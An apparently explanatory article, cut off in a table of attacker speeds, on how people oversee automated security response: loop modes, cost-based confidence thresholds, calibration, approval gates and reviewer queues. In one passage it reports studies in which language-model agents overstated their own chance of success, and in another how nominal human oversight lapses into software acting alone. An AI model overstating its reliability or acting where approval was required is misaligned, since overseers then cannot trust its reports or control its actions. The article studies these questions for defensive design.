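# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of automated security response, and who should set the confidence threshold

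## What automated security response is and where people oversee it

Automated security response is the use of software to investigate a suspected cyberattack and act against it, for instance by locking a user's account or cutting a computer off from the network. People may approve each action before it happens, supervise the software as it acts and step in when something looks wrong, or find out later. The software usually attaches a confidence score to its verdict, an estimate of how likely it is that the event is a real attack. Someone has to set the threshold, the score at which the software acts without human approval, and that person may work for the organisation under attack (the customer) or the company that makes or runs the product (the vendor).

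### From alert to containment

In one example of a suspicious login, a payroll clerk signs in at the office at ten in the morning, and forty minutes later someone signs in to the same account, with the right password, from a country where the firm has no staff.

The security operations centre (SOC) is the team responsible for noticing this. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools SOCs use. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from many sources and compares them against rules. One common rule looks for two logins from places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time between the logins, and in this case it produces an alert. Endpoint detection and response software (EDR) monitors activity on each laptop and server, flags abnormal behaviour,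 and can isolate the machine. If malware on the clerk's laptop stole the password, the first trace of it may be in the EDR data.

The next step is triage, which means closing the alert as harmless or escalating it for further work. An analyst doing this by hand checks whether the foreign address belongs to a VPN service that staff use, whether the clerk is travelling, whether the second login passed the extra check on the clerk's phone, and whether the new session has set up a rule that forwards email to an outside address. In the staffing scheme that Mohsin and colleagues set out, junior analysts do the monitoring and first triage, and a second tier investigates what they escalate.

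If the evidence points to an intruder, the second tier moves to containment, which limits an attack in progress. In the clerk's case, they disable the account, end its open sessions, and perhaps isolate the laptop. Repairing the damage (a new password, a clean machine) comes later, during recovery.

SOCs automated parts of this sequence well before language models arrived. They wrote playbooks, which are scripts of if-then steps, such as ending the session and opening a ticket if the login comes from a new country and the phone check failed. The platforms that run playbooks can block addresses, isolate machines and revoke access with very little human input, but according to Mohsin and colleagues, fixed rules adapt badly to attack patterns that nobody foresaw. Newer products hand triage to a language model, which gathers the evidence and reaches a verdict. Unlike a simple if-then rule, which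 either matches or doesn't, a model's verdict carries a degree of doubt, so every action raises the question of how much doubt is acceptable.

The usual argument for automating is volume. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. In different places, and from different sources, they also put the share of false alerts at "up to" 80%, at 90% and at "up to 99%". These figures vary too much to support anything more exact than "most alerts are false". The other argument is speed. An IBM figure in the same paper puts the average breach at 204 days to identify and another 73 to contain. That average covers organisations that suffered a breach, and most of the delay came before anyone had noticed a problem, so it supports faster detection and triage more than it supports skipping a five-minute approval.

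### The two errors

The software can act on a harmless event, or it can miss an attack.

Suppose the clerk was using a VPN that routes traffic through another country. The software disables the account, and the clerk can't run payroll. *Human "In" vs "On" the Loop*, an article from the security software vendor Fluency Security, points out that security tools work mostly by restricting what someone or something can do, so a mistaken restriction is a problem for the business. Making the action reversible helps, but the lockout still disrupts work while it lasts. How much depends on whose account it is, how quickly somebody restores it, and when it happens, since an hour without email may be a nuisance for the clerk on an ordinary day but worse on payday.

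Now suppose the login came from an intruder and the software closed the alert. The intruder keeps the session, reads the mail, and uses what is in it to reach other machines. Mohsin and colleagues list downtime, higher costs and trouble with regulators among the consequences of failures in triage and response. The harm from this error varies much more than the harm from the other error. Many missed intrusions do little damage, but a few end with ransomware across the whole company.

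Mistaken lockouts are also easier to notice than missed attacks, because a clerk who can't log in phones the help desk within minutes, while nobody complains about an alert that the software wrongly closed. An organisation that judges its automation by complaints will therefore count nearly all of these lockouts but very few of the missed attacks, unless someone looks for them.

A false alarm becomes a false action when an automated playbook acts on it. An analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but a playbook responding to the same alarm can lock a clerk out of an account. Sending every alarm to a person doesn't prevent missed alerts, because analysts who handle too many false alarms get tired and start to overlook real attacks. Human review also delays the response, and if a correct verdict sits in a queue for three hours, the intruder has three more hours to act.

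Raising the confidence threshold for action generally reduces wrongful lockouts but leaves more attacks running, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### In, on and out of the loop

Say the software gives the clerk's second login a score of 92%, and its recommended action is to disable the account.

With a *human in the loop*, the software stops there and waits for an analyst to review the evidence and approve the recommendation. The account stays open until then, even if the alert arrives at three in the morning and nobody is on shift.

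With a *human on the loop*, the software disables the account at once. A supervising analyst sees this and can restore the account or stop the software's next action, such as isolating the laptop.

With a *human out of the loop*, the software disables the account and people find out later, perhaps from a weekly summary, or not at all.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) divides security actions in much the same way, as part of a longer scale of autonomy. Ghanem remarks that most disputes about "human oversight" are really about whether the speaker means in the loop or on it. That seems right, though the remark leaves out a further confusion about what "on the loop" means.

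For Ghanem, a person on the loop can veto or halt the system in real time, and also audits a sample of its actions later. Fluency Security gives the phrase another meaning. There, the AI completes its work and presents the finished result, and a person then checks the quality and corrects what needs correcting. Nobody need be watching while the software acts. Mohsin and colleagues manage to use both senses. In one place their analysts have live monitoring and override controls; in another, describing the same degree of autonomy, the analysts supervise by periodic review or step in only when the AI flags something uncertain or new. (The heading over that second description is "Human-in-the-Loop", which doesn't help.)

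If an analyst is watching, the clerk's mistaken lockout at 10:40 might be over by 10:50. If the reviewer goes through the week's cases on Friday, the lockout lasts until then, unless the clerk's complaints get it lifted sooner. Until that happens, the person is effectively out of the loop as far as the clerk is concerned. But the reviewer has more time, knows more about how the case turned out, and may notice that the software makes the same mistake with every employee who uses a particular VPN. Later review can therefore improve future decisions, although it comes too late to stop the current mistake.

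A buyer who reads "human on the loop" in a product description should therefore ask who is watching, at what hours, and what they can undo. Vendors have an interest in the looser meaning because it lets them describe a product that acts without approval as supervised. Fluency Security does acknowledge a drawback of on-the-loop operation, listing a greater risk of temporary disruption in its own comparison of the two modes.

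### Where the terms come from

An older vocabulary describes this distinction better. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The operator sees through a camera in murky water and sends commands over a link that may be slow or noisy, so it makes sense to let the vehicle do some things by itself, and the question was how much to leave to it.

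Their answer included a scale of ten levels. At level one, the person does everything until the job is ready for the computer to carry out. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. At level seven, it does the whole job and must then report what it did. At level eight, it reports only if asked, and at level nine, only if it decides the person should be told. At level ten, the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

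Security writers now call level five "in the loop". Levels six and seven, which Sheridan and Verplank listed separately, are close to the two arrangements now called "on the loop". Level six also describes an option that the three-way division tends to hide, in which the software announces that it will disable the clerk's account in ten minutes unless someone objects. The delay protects the account from a hasty mistake only if someone reads the announcement, and it gives an intruder ten more minutes to use the account.

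Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the scale was a response to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that it gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, but according to the book, that was never the scale's purpose in the original report. Similarly, if a security product's documentation gives its level on a scale of autonomy, that doesn't settle whether the product should operate at that level.

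A single scale also can't show that parts of the same task are automated to different degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four functions, each of which can be automated more or less: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. For the clerk's login, software might collect all the logs with no human help, do nearly all of the analysis, recommend a decision, and leave the final click to an analyst. The team would correctly call this human-in-the-loop, but the analyst is approving a case that the software assembled. If the software never fetched the clerk's travel booking, the analyst may not know it exists.

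Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An analyst who used to investigate now checks investigations, which is a different skill. Mohsin and colleagues treat human involvement much more simply, defining it as H = 1 − A, where A is the system's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula captures the rough idea that people are less involved when the system is more autonomous. But it can't distinguish an analyst who watches the system live from one who reviews its actions at the end of the week, since both could have the same H. It also can't represent a system that is highly automated in analysis but barely automated in action.

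The phrase "on the loop" owes much of its popularity to the military. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report arguing for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, quotes a US Air Force prediction that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The report sorts robotic weapons into three groups. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command, on-the-loop weapons do so under an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons do so with no human input. Terms varied even in discussions of weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted in a review of US policy that the Defense Department's directive used "semi-autonomous weapon system" where *Losing Humanity* used "human-in-the-loop weapon".

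Human Rights Watch also saw that the middle category can easily become a formality. One example is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The report quotes the military analyst Peter Singer, who said that the operator really has only a veto, with half a second to use it, and that few operators are willing to overrule what they take to be the machine's better judgement. The report therefore counts some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, because their supervision is so limited that they are effectively out-of-the-loop weapons. This broad definition of autonomy suited Human Rights Watch's campaign for a ban, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the campaign, since a veto is useful only if a person has the time, information and nerve to use it.

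The comparison with security is limited because an analyst can restore the clerk's account, but nobody can call back an artillery shell. Acting before a person reviews the decision is therefore much easier to defend in a SOC than on a battlefield, provided that someone actually restores the account.

### Mode, threshold and who chose them

Arguments about automated response often mix up three matters that an organisation can settle separately: the oversight mode, which determines whether the software may disable the clerk's account without a person's approval; the threshold, which is how high the software's confidence must be before it acts; and who makes those two choices.

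Each action has its own oversight mode, and one product usually combines several modes. Ghanem would let software sort and de-duplicate alerts with nobody in the loop, and would let it block a suspicious source under supervision if the block expires automatically. Isolating a live production machine would need prior approval unless the organisation has tested that it can restore the machine automatically. Closing an alert is also an action, though it is easily overlooked. A product that requires approval for every lockout may still close nine out of ten alerts without showing them to anyone. Its owner can truthfully say that a person approves all containment, even though the software alone determines which attacks that person learns about.

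A firm can change the confidence threshold without changing the mode of oversight. Suppose it sees a thousand suspicious logins a month and lets software disable accounts with an analyst on the loop. The software might lock four accounts a month at a 99% threshold and sixty at 70%. An analyst can review four lockouts properly but may only skim sixty, so lowering the threshold can weaken oversight even if the written policy stays the same.

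The person who approves an action is often not the person who set the rules. Ghanem proposes dividing responsibility among an operator, who approves individual actions; a supervisor, who adjusts the system's limits and can halt it; and an accountable owner, who sets the policy and answers for the results. The owner also sets and records the policy's cut-offs, such as what counts as a severe consequence. Ghanem wants this owner to be independent of the team that builds or operates the models, but offers no trial showing that organisations that divide responsibility this way make fewer mistakes.

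In practice, the customer's head of security might set the threshold, or the vendor's staff might if they run the service for the customer, or it might be a default that nobody has reviewed since installation. In the last case, the vendor chose how readily the clerk loses access, even if the customer's written policy says that its own staff control every response.

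## How a confidence score becomes an action

Once a firm has estimated the cost of a mistaken lockout and of a missed attack, it can calculate the threshold for acting with simple algebra.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the event is an attack, F the cost of acting on a harmless event, and M the cost of leaving a real attack alone. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the software acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Leaving the event alone has an expected cost of pM. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to

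p > F / (F + M).

If a missed attack and a mistaken lockout are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a missed attack is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10%. Only the ratio matters, so a firm can use the rule without putting a dollar figure on either error, as long as it can estimate roughly how many times worse one is than the other.

To illustrate with made-up costs, suppose a missed attack costs $50,000 on average, isolating a harmless laptop costs $2,000 in lost work, and isolating a harmless production server costs $200,000 in lost sales. The threshold is about 4% for the laptop and 80% for the server. At a score of 50%, the software should isolate the laptop and leave the server running.

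A firm that estimates M from its own uneventful history will probably set it too low, because a few ruinous attacks dominate the average. M should also include only the harm that acting would prevent. If an intruder copied the mailbox an hour ago, disabling the account doesn't undo that, so M should exclude the harm from the copied mail.

### Adding a reviewer

Most firms have a third option, which is to ask an analyst. Say a review costs r in the analyst's time, and a real attack does harm d while it waits in the queue. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. The expected cost of a review is then r + pd, and comparing it with the other two options gives two thresholds:

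- close the alert when p < r / (M − d)
- act without asking when p > (F − r) / (F + d)

Anything in between goes to a person. The table uses r = $30 and d = $5,000 with the same made-up costs as before. Its last two rows drop the assumption of a perfect reviewer.

| | Laptop (F = $2,000) | Production server (F = $200,000) |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer: act above | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Perfect reviewer: close below | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
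| Perfect reviewer: act above | 0.28 | 0.975 |
| Fallible reviewer: close below | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Fallible reviewer: act above | 0.16 | 0.95 |

With a perfect reviewer, the system isolates the laptop at a score of 92% but sends the server to an analyst. The lower threshold is one in 1,500 for both machines, because a review costs $30 and saves $45,000 when it finds an attack. F, the cost of isolating a harmless machine, does not affect this threshold because a perfect reviewer never makes that mistake.

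The upper threshold depends heavily on how fast the analysts are. If alerts sit in the queue overnight and an attack does $20,000 of harm in that time, the laptop's threshold falls from 0.28 to 0.09 and the server's from 0.975 to 0.91. A firm whose analysts work only by day therefore has a reason to let the software act on weaker evidence at night. On a busy day, r is more than the analyst's wage because reviewing one alert keeps another waiting.

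Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose the reviewer recognises a share s of real attacks and wrongly approves action on a share b of harmless events. The two rules become:

- close when p < (r + bF) / (s(M − d) + bF)
- act when p > ((1 − b)F − r) / ((1 − b)F + sd + (1 − s)M)

The last two rows of the table use s = 90% and b = 5%. Review is now less useful, so the band of cases that go to a person narrows from both ends. The largest change is in the server's lower threshold, which rises from 0.0007 to 0.20, because a reviewer who wrongly isolates one harmless server in twenty costs the firm an average of $10,000 per harmless alert. If the reviewer wrongly isolated only one in a hundred, the lower threshold would still be about 0.05. For a server alert with a 15% chance of being an attack, a second person should probably check before anyone isolates the machine, but the formula includes only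 one reviewer.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The usual starting point for letting a classifier decline to answer is a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, describes the rule as assigning a cost to a correct prediction (usually zero), a larger cost to a wrong one, and a cost between the two to declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the form for two classes. If an error costs 1 and declining costs c, the classifier should answer yes when p is above 1 − c, answer no when p is below c, and otherwise decline. The perfect-reviewer formulas above extend Chow's rule to security by allowing unequal error costs and adding a cost for delay, and they reduce to it when F = M = 1, r = c and d = 0.

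The same paper points out that the rule doesn't need an exact probability. If c is 0.2, scores of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the software only has to determine which side of the threshold a case is on. This helps at the laptop's upper threshold of 0.28, but much less at 0.0007, where the software must distinguish a one in 1,000 chance of an attack from a one in 2,000 chance. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are significantly wrong.

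Chow's rule also ignores who receives the rejected cases. Research on "learning to defer" compares the model with the person case by case. In the simplest version, the system hands over a case when the person is more likely than the model to be right about it. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends this to people whose reliability changes over time, which would cover an analyst at the end of a night shift. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) adds that a case should go to the expert when it is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert. Suppose the clerk's login scores 60% because the software has no data on whether she is travelling. An analyst can phone her and ask. If it scores 60% because the login server kept no logs that morning, the analyst has no more information than the software.

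Handing the whole decision to a person may also waste information the software has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that even the best deferral policy can be worse than asking the person for the missing fact and letting the model combine it with its own data. In its medical example, the model has the patient's vital signs and a doctor can take the patient's history. In the clerk's case, the software could ask her manager one question instead of passing the file to an analyst.

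There is little evidence on any of this from working SOCs. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews a learning-to-defer system for alerts. Its developers reported 37% fewer deferrals and better prioritisation, but the test used simulated analyst feedback on public benchmark data, and they didn't disclose their baselines.

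### Rare attacks

In these formulas, p is the probability that this particular event is an attack, given all the data the software has. It can differ greatly from the detector's accuracy because attacks are rare.

Suppose 10 of 100,000 events are attacks, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless events. On average it flags 9.9 attacks and 100 harmless events, so its precision is 9.9 / 109.9, or about 9%, even though it classifies about 99.9% of all events correctly. A firm that read "99% detection" as p = 0.99 would isolate its production servers in response to these alarms. With the costs used above and a perfect reviewer, an alarm with a 9% chance of being real should go to an analyst, whichever machine it concerns.

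This is the base-rate problem, and the standard account of it in security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, precision would be about 2%. The detection rate matters far less, since at the one-in-100,000 false alarm rate, catching only 70% of intrusions lowers precision from 66% to 58%. The installation is hypothetical, but the argument holds wherever harmless events vastly outnumber attacks.

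Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks, even though detection tools had already discarded most events. At $30 a review, an analyst who read these alerts at random would spend an average of $300,000 to find one linked to an attack, and finding it would save $45,000. Reviewing the average alert therefore costs more than it saves, and the software is useful to the extent that it can pick out the few alerts that are far more suspicious than average.

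Ndichu and colleagues describe the damage from a wrongly suppressed attack as unbounded. If M were unbounded, the lower threshold would fall to zero and a person would have to read every alert. The survey also reports that filters in production are typically held to missing under 2% of attacks, so the firms running them have accepted, at least implicitly, that M is finite. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every signal is expensive when so few users are intruders, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

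### Why 99% precision is not a 99% threshold

Precision is an average over all the actions that a system took. A threshold concerns the least certain of them.

Suppose the software isolates 1,000 machines, 900 with a 99.9% chance of a real attack and 100 with a 91% chance. It will be wrong about 10 times, nearly always in the smaller group. Its precision is therefore about 99%, even though its threshold is no higher than 91%.

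If the machines are production servers, the 99% standard was too low and those 100 isolations were a mistake. Each has a 9% chance of causing $200,000 of harm, for an expected cost of $18,000, while a perfect review would have cost $4,580, including the harm done during the wait. Over the 100 servers, the firm loses about $1.3 million by skipping review. If the machines are laptops, isolating one costs $180 on average and review still costs $4,580, so automatic isolation was the right choice, and the standard could have been much lower than 99%.

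When a vendor such as Microsoft quotes 99%, the customer needs to know whether the figure is an average or a minimum, and which actions it covers. The customer can check by asking for the precision of actions just above the threshold, although there may be too few of them to judge.

### Calibration

All of this assumes that the system is well calibrated, so that a score of 92% means a 92% chance of an attack.

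To check calibration, a firm collects past cases with known outcomes, sorts them into bins by score (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), and compares the average score in each bin with the share of cases that turned out to be attacks. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the two, weighted by each bin's share of the cases. An ECE of zero is perfect. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the score and y is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. It also reflects how well a system tells attacks from harmless events, which ECE doesn't. Software that gave every alert in the SOC described above a score of 0.01% would therefore have an ECE near zero, even though its scores couldn't help anyone pick out the attacks.

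In security, a low ECE can also hide a serious fault. Suppose 99,900 of 100,000 events correctly score close to zero, and the other 100 score 99% although only half of them are attacks. The ECE is only about 0.0005, but half of the automated lockouts are wrong. The relevant measure is calibration among the cases near and above the threshold.

Errors can also cluster. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives the example of a model that is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time, but whose mistakes all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though its failures are entirely predictable. The equivalent in a SOC is software that keeps wrongly locking out users of the same VPN.

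Poor calibration can often be fixed. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found language models whose confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones well, but were far from the models' actual accuracy. A firm can then fit a curve that converts raw scores into observed frequencies. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never goes down. Neither method helps if the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Both also need known outcomes to learn from, and these are scarcest for alerts the software closed, because usually nobody reviews them.

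### A test on security data

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) combined calibration with a cost-based threshold. They trained two conventional classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, on UNSW-NB15, a public set of labelled network traffic, and treated each test record as an alert to escalate or close. They set the cost of a missed attack at 10 and a false alarm at 1, so the basic rule gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09.

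They compared three conditions. The baseline escalated alerts with a raw score of at least 0.5. The "misaligned" condition raised the raw-score threshold to 0.7, to represent analysts who escalate only when the displayed confidence is high. The "aligned" condition used calibrated scores with the 0.09 threshold.

| | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
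| Logistic regression, misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The aligned condition cut the total cost by more than 80% with logistic regression and more than 90% with the random forest. Chowdhury and Tanvir attribute this to better-aligned "trust signals" on the analyst's screen, but they simulated every analyst as a fixed threshold. They leave a planned study with 40 people to future work.

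The design also can't show how much calibration contributed, because the aligned condition changed both the scores and the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.09 would probably catch many more attacks even with raw scores, and when a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the total depends mostly on how many attacks are caught. A condition with raw scores and a 0.09 threshold would have separated the two effects. The results table has no row for escalating everything, which would miss no attacks and is an obvious comparison when misses count so heavily.

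The aligned condition also included a safety rule that escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 0.45 and 0.55, on the grounds that the model's prediction is uncertain. This rule never changes a decision, because the software already escalates everything above 0.09. With these costs, the close decisions are at scores around 0.09 rather than 0.5. The misaligned condition wasn't uniformly worse than the baseline, as its total cost was slightly lower for the random forest. The study does support the basic rule that if misses cost ten times as much as false alarms, a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 is far too high for escalating an alert to a person.

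### Confidence from language models

The classifiers in that study compute a probability as part of classification. A language model that triages alerts usually writes its confidence as part of its answer, and there is less reason to expect that number to match outcomes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier evaluations found systematic overconfidence and large effects from prompt wording. According to *Position* (2026), calibration can get worse again after reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training.

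Results differ a great deal between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Guessing at random among the four options and always reporting 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was among the newest. That result matters because a cheap, fast model is an attractive choice for reading thousands of alerts, although quiz questions are very different from security logs.

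Longer tasks seem to be harder to judge. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked each model, in a separate run, to review its finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average and succeeded 35% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded 22% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded 27% of the time. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

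Platt scaling reduced the GPT model's ECE to 0.01, but the model's confidence barely distinguished its successes from its failures. Given one of each, it would rate the success higher only 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. Rescaling a score like that mostly moves every estimate towards the 35% average, so in a SOC nearly every alert would land on the same side of the threshold. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) reports better results from a separate calibrator that uses signals from the agent's whole run, with improvements in both calibration and discrimination across eight benchmarks.

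Direct evidence on security tasks is more limited. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) had GPT-4o, now an old model, extract facts such as the attacker's name from 350 threat reports. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words in its output. Without examples in the prompt, ECE ranged from 0.13 to 0.28 depending on the kind of fact. Fine-tuning the model on similar reports improved calibration for one of the four kinds and worsened it for the other three, in one case raising ECE from 0.25 to 0.48.

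*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) tested phishing detection on 1,500 emails with three language models and Jev, a model built to return a decision and a probability instead of text. Expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.16 and 0.22 for all four. The systems saw only summary fields such as the sender, the subject line and a count of spelling errors, and each ran once, so their ranking means little. A bigger problem is the base rate, because half of the emails were phishing. Jev had a precision of 71% and a recall of 98%, which implies that it flagged 38% of the legitimate mail. If one email in a hundred were phishing, the same error rates would give a precision of about 2.5%, and scores calibrated on the test set would be far too high.

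*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert triage case much like the payroll clerk's. A user's account logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from one internal address. An agent running on GPT-4.1 classified this as an attack with a confidence of 0.95, on the grounds that the logins were too close together for a person. A second agent generated the counterargument that the logs contained no failed login and no outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. A third agent compared the two arguments and correctly closed the alert. With the 0.28 threshold, software acting on the first agent's score would have isolated a laptop.

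The third agent had instructions to judge the evidence and not to use the other agents' confidence as a threshold. Over 1,247 alerts, it overturned the first agent 31 times and was right each time. Tsegai and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the three agents' confidence matched outcomes, so nobody yet knows whether a stated 0.95 can serve as p, even in this more accurate system.

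## Approving every action before it happens

A score of 0.95 may not mean a 95% chance of an attack, so one safeguard is to have a person approve every action. This works only if someone checks each case and responds in time.

### What happens at an approval gate

When the software recommends disabling the payroll clerk's account, it sends a request to an analyst's queue. The request lists the account, the command the software would run and how to undo it.

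The analyst should see the evidence, the confidence score and the reach of the action. The evidence includes the two logins, the result of the phone check and any new forwarding rule. Ghanem adds its provenance, or where each piece came from. Provenance is especially important when a language model wrote the summary, because "the phone check failed" may be a line from the login server's log or the model's own inference, and the analyst has to open the log to find out. Reach means everything else the action would affect. If the clerk's account also sends the payroll file to the bank at noon, disabling it at 11:50 could delay everyone's pay.

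The simplest gate lets the analyst approve or reject an action. A better one also lets them ask for more evidence or choose a smaller action, such as ending the open sessions and making the clerk log in again with her phone. The alert should stay open after a rejection, because an analyst may think a lockout is excessive but still suspect an intruder. If the request has waited three hours, the software should check the facts again before acting on the approval, because by then the clerk may have changed her password or the intruder may have moved to another account.

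### When nobody answers

A gate also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. The software can escalate the request to another person, proceed with the action, or cancel it. Without a rule, the request waits, and the action is effectively cancelled until someone looks at it.

The made-up costs from the previous section allow a comparison ($50,000 for a missed attack, $2,000 for isolating a harmless laptop and $200,000 for a harmless production server). Suppose that $5,000 of the attack's harm has already happened during the first wait, that waking a second analyst costs $100, that a real attack does another $5,000 of harm before they answer, and that they always decide correctly. The expected costs from this point on are:

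| | Proceed | Cancel | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 92% chance of an attack | $160 | $41,400 | $4,700 |
| Server, 92% chance of an attack | $16,000 | $41,400 | $4,700 |
| Server, 50% chance of an attack | $100,000 | $22,500 | $2,600 |

The software should isolate the laptop and escalate both server cases. If the second analyst also doesn't answer, the basic rule for acting without a reviewer applies, so the software should isolate the server at 92% confidence and leave it running at 50%. A single timeout setting for the whole product would be wrong for at least one of these cases.

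An intruder who learns that approval requests lapse overnight has a reason to attack then. If unanswered requests go ahead by default instead, the software acts alone whenever the analysts are asleep or busy, even though the written policy requires approval. That is level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless someone stops it, and a firm that thinks it bought level five may not notice the difference. Ghanem takes a stricter position, under which the software must wait for approval unless an accountable person has authorised that type of action in advance. If an unauthorised action can't wait, the software may not take it.

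### How many requests a team can review

Large organisations face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day, according to *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026). At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. Because alerts also arrive at weekends, a firm would need about 88 analysts working five days a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. The SANS Institute's summary of the paper gives figures of 4,500 alerts and nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. The arithmetic is correct, though TandemTrace, which sponsored the paper and whose AI platform it uses as an example, benefits from that conclusion.

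But that calculation covers every alert, and an approval gate applies only to proposed actions. Suppose the software proposes containment for 1% of the 3,000 alerts. Reviewing those 30 requests would take five hours a day, which one analyst per shift could fit in alongside other work. The volume of alerts is therefore a good argument against having people do all the triage, but a weak one against having them approve containment. The drawback is that the software alone determines which 2,970 alerts never become requests.

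The daily total also hides how long each request waits. For one analyst, with requests arriving at random and review times following an exponential distribution, the average wait before a review begins is

s × u / (1 − u),

where s is the average review time and u is the share of the analyst's time that reviews take up. With one analyst on duty around the clock and ten-minute reviews, 30 requests a day give an average wait of under three minutes. At 115 requests a day the analyst is busy 80% of the time and the average wait is 40 minutes. At 137 it is more than three hours, even though the analyst still gets through the day's work.

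Real attacks are less regular than the formula assumes. If a phishing campaign catches 40 employees within a few minutes, a lone analyst reviewing their accounts one by one won't reach the last account for six and a half hours. Grouping the requests into one case avoids the delay, but a single approval then locks out all 40 employees.

### How fast attackers move

Whether a 40-minute wait matters depends on what the intruder does in that time. Several security companies published figures for 2025, but the figures measure different things. The sources include CrowdStrike (2026), ReliaQuest (2026), Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant.

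| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Initial access to movement onto another system, for criminal groups ("breakout time") | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest |
| ReliaQuest | Time to movement within the organisation | 34 minutes on average, 4 minutes at the fastest |
| Palo Alto Networks | Initial access to theft of data | 72 minutes in the fastest cases |
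| Mandiant | Initial access to hand-off to a second criminal group | 22 seconds at the median |

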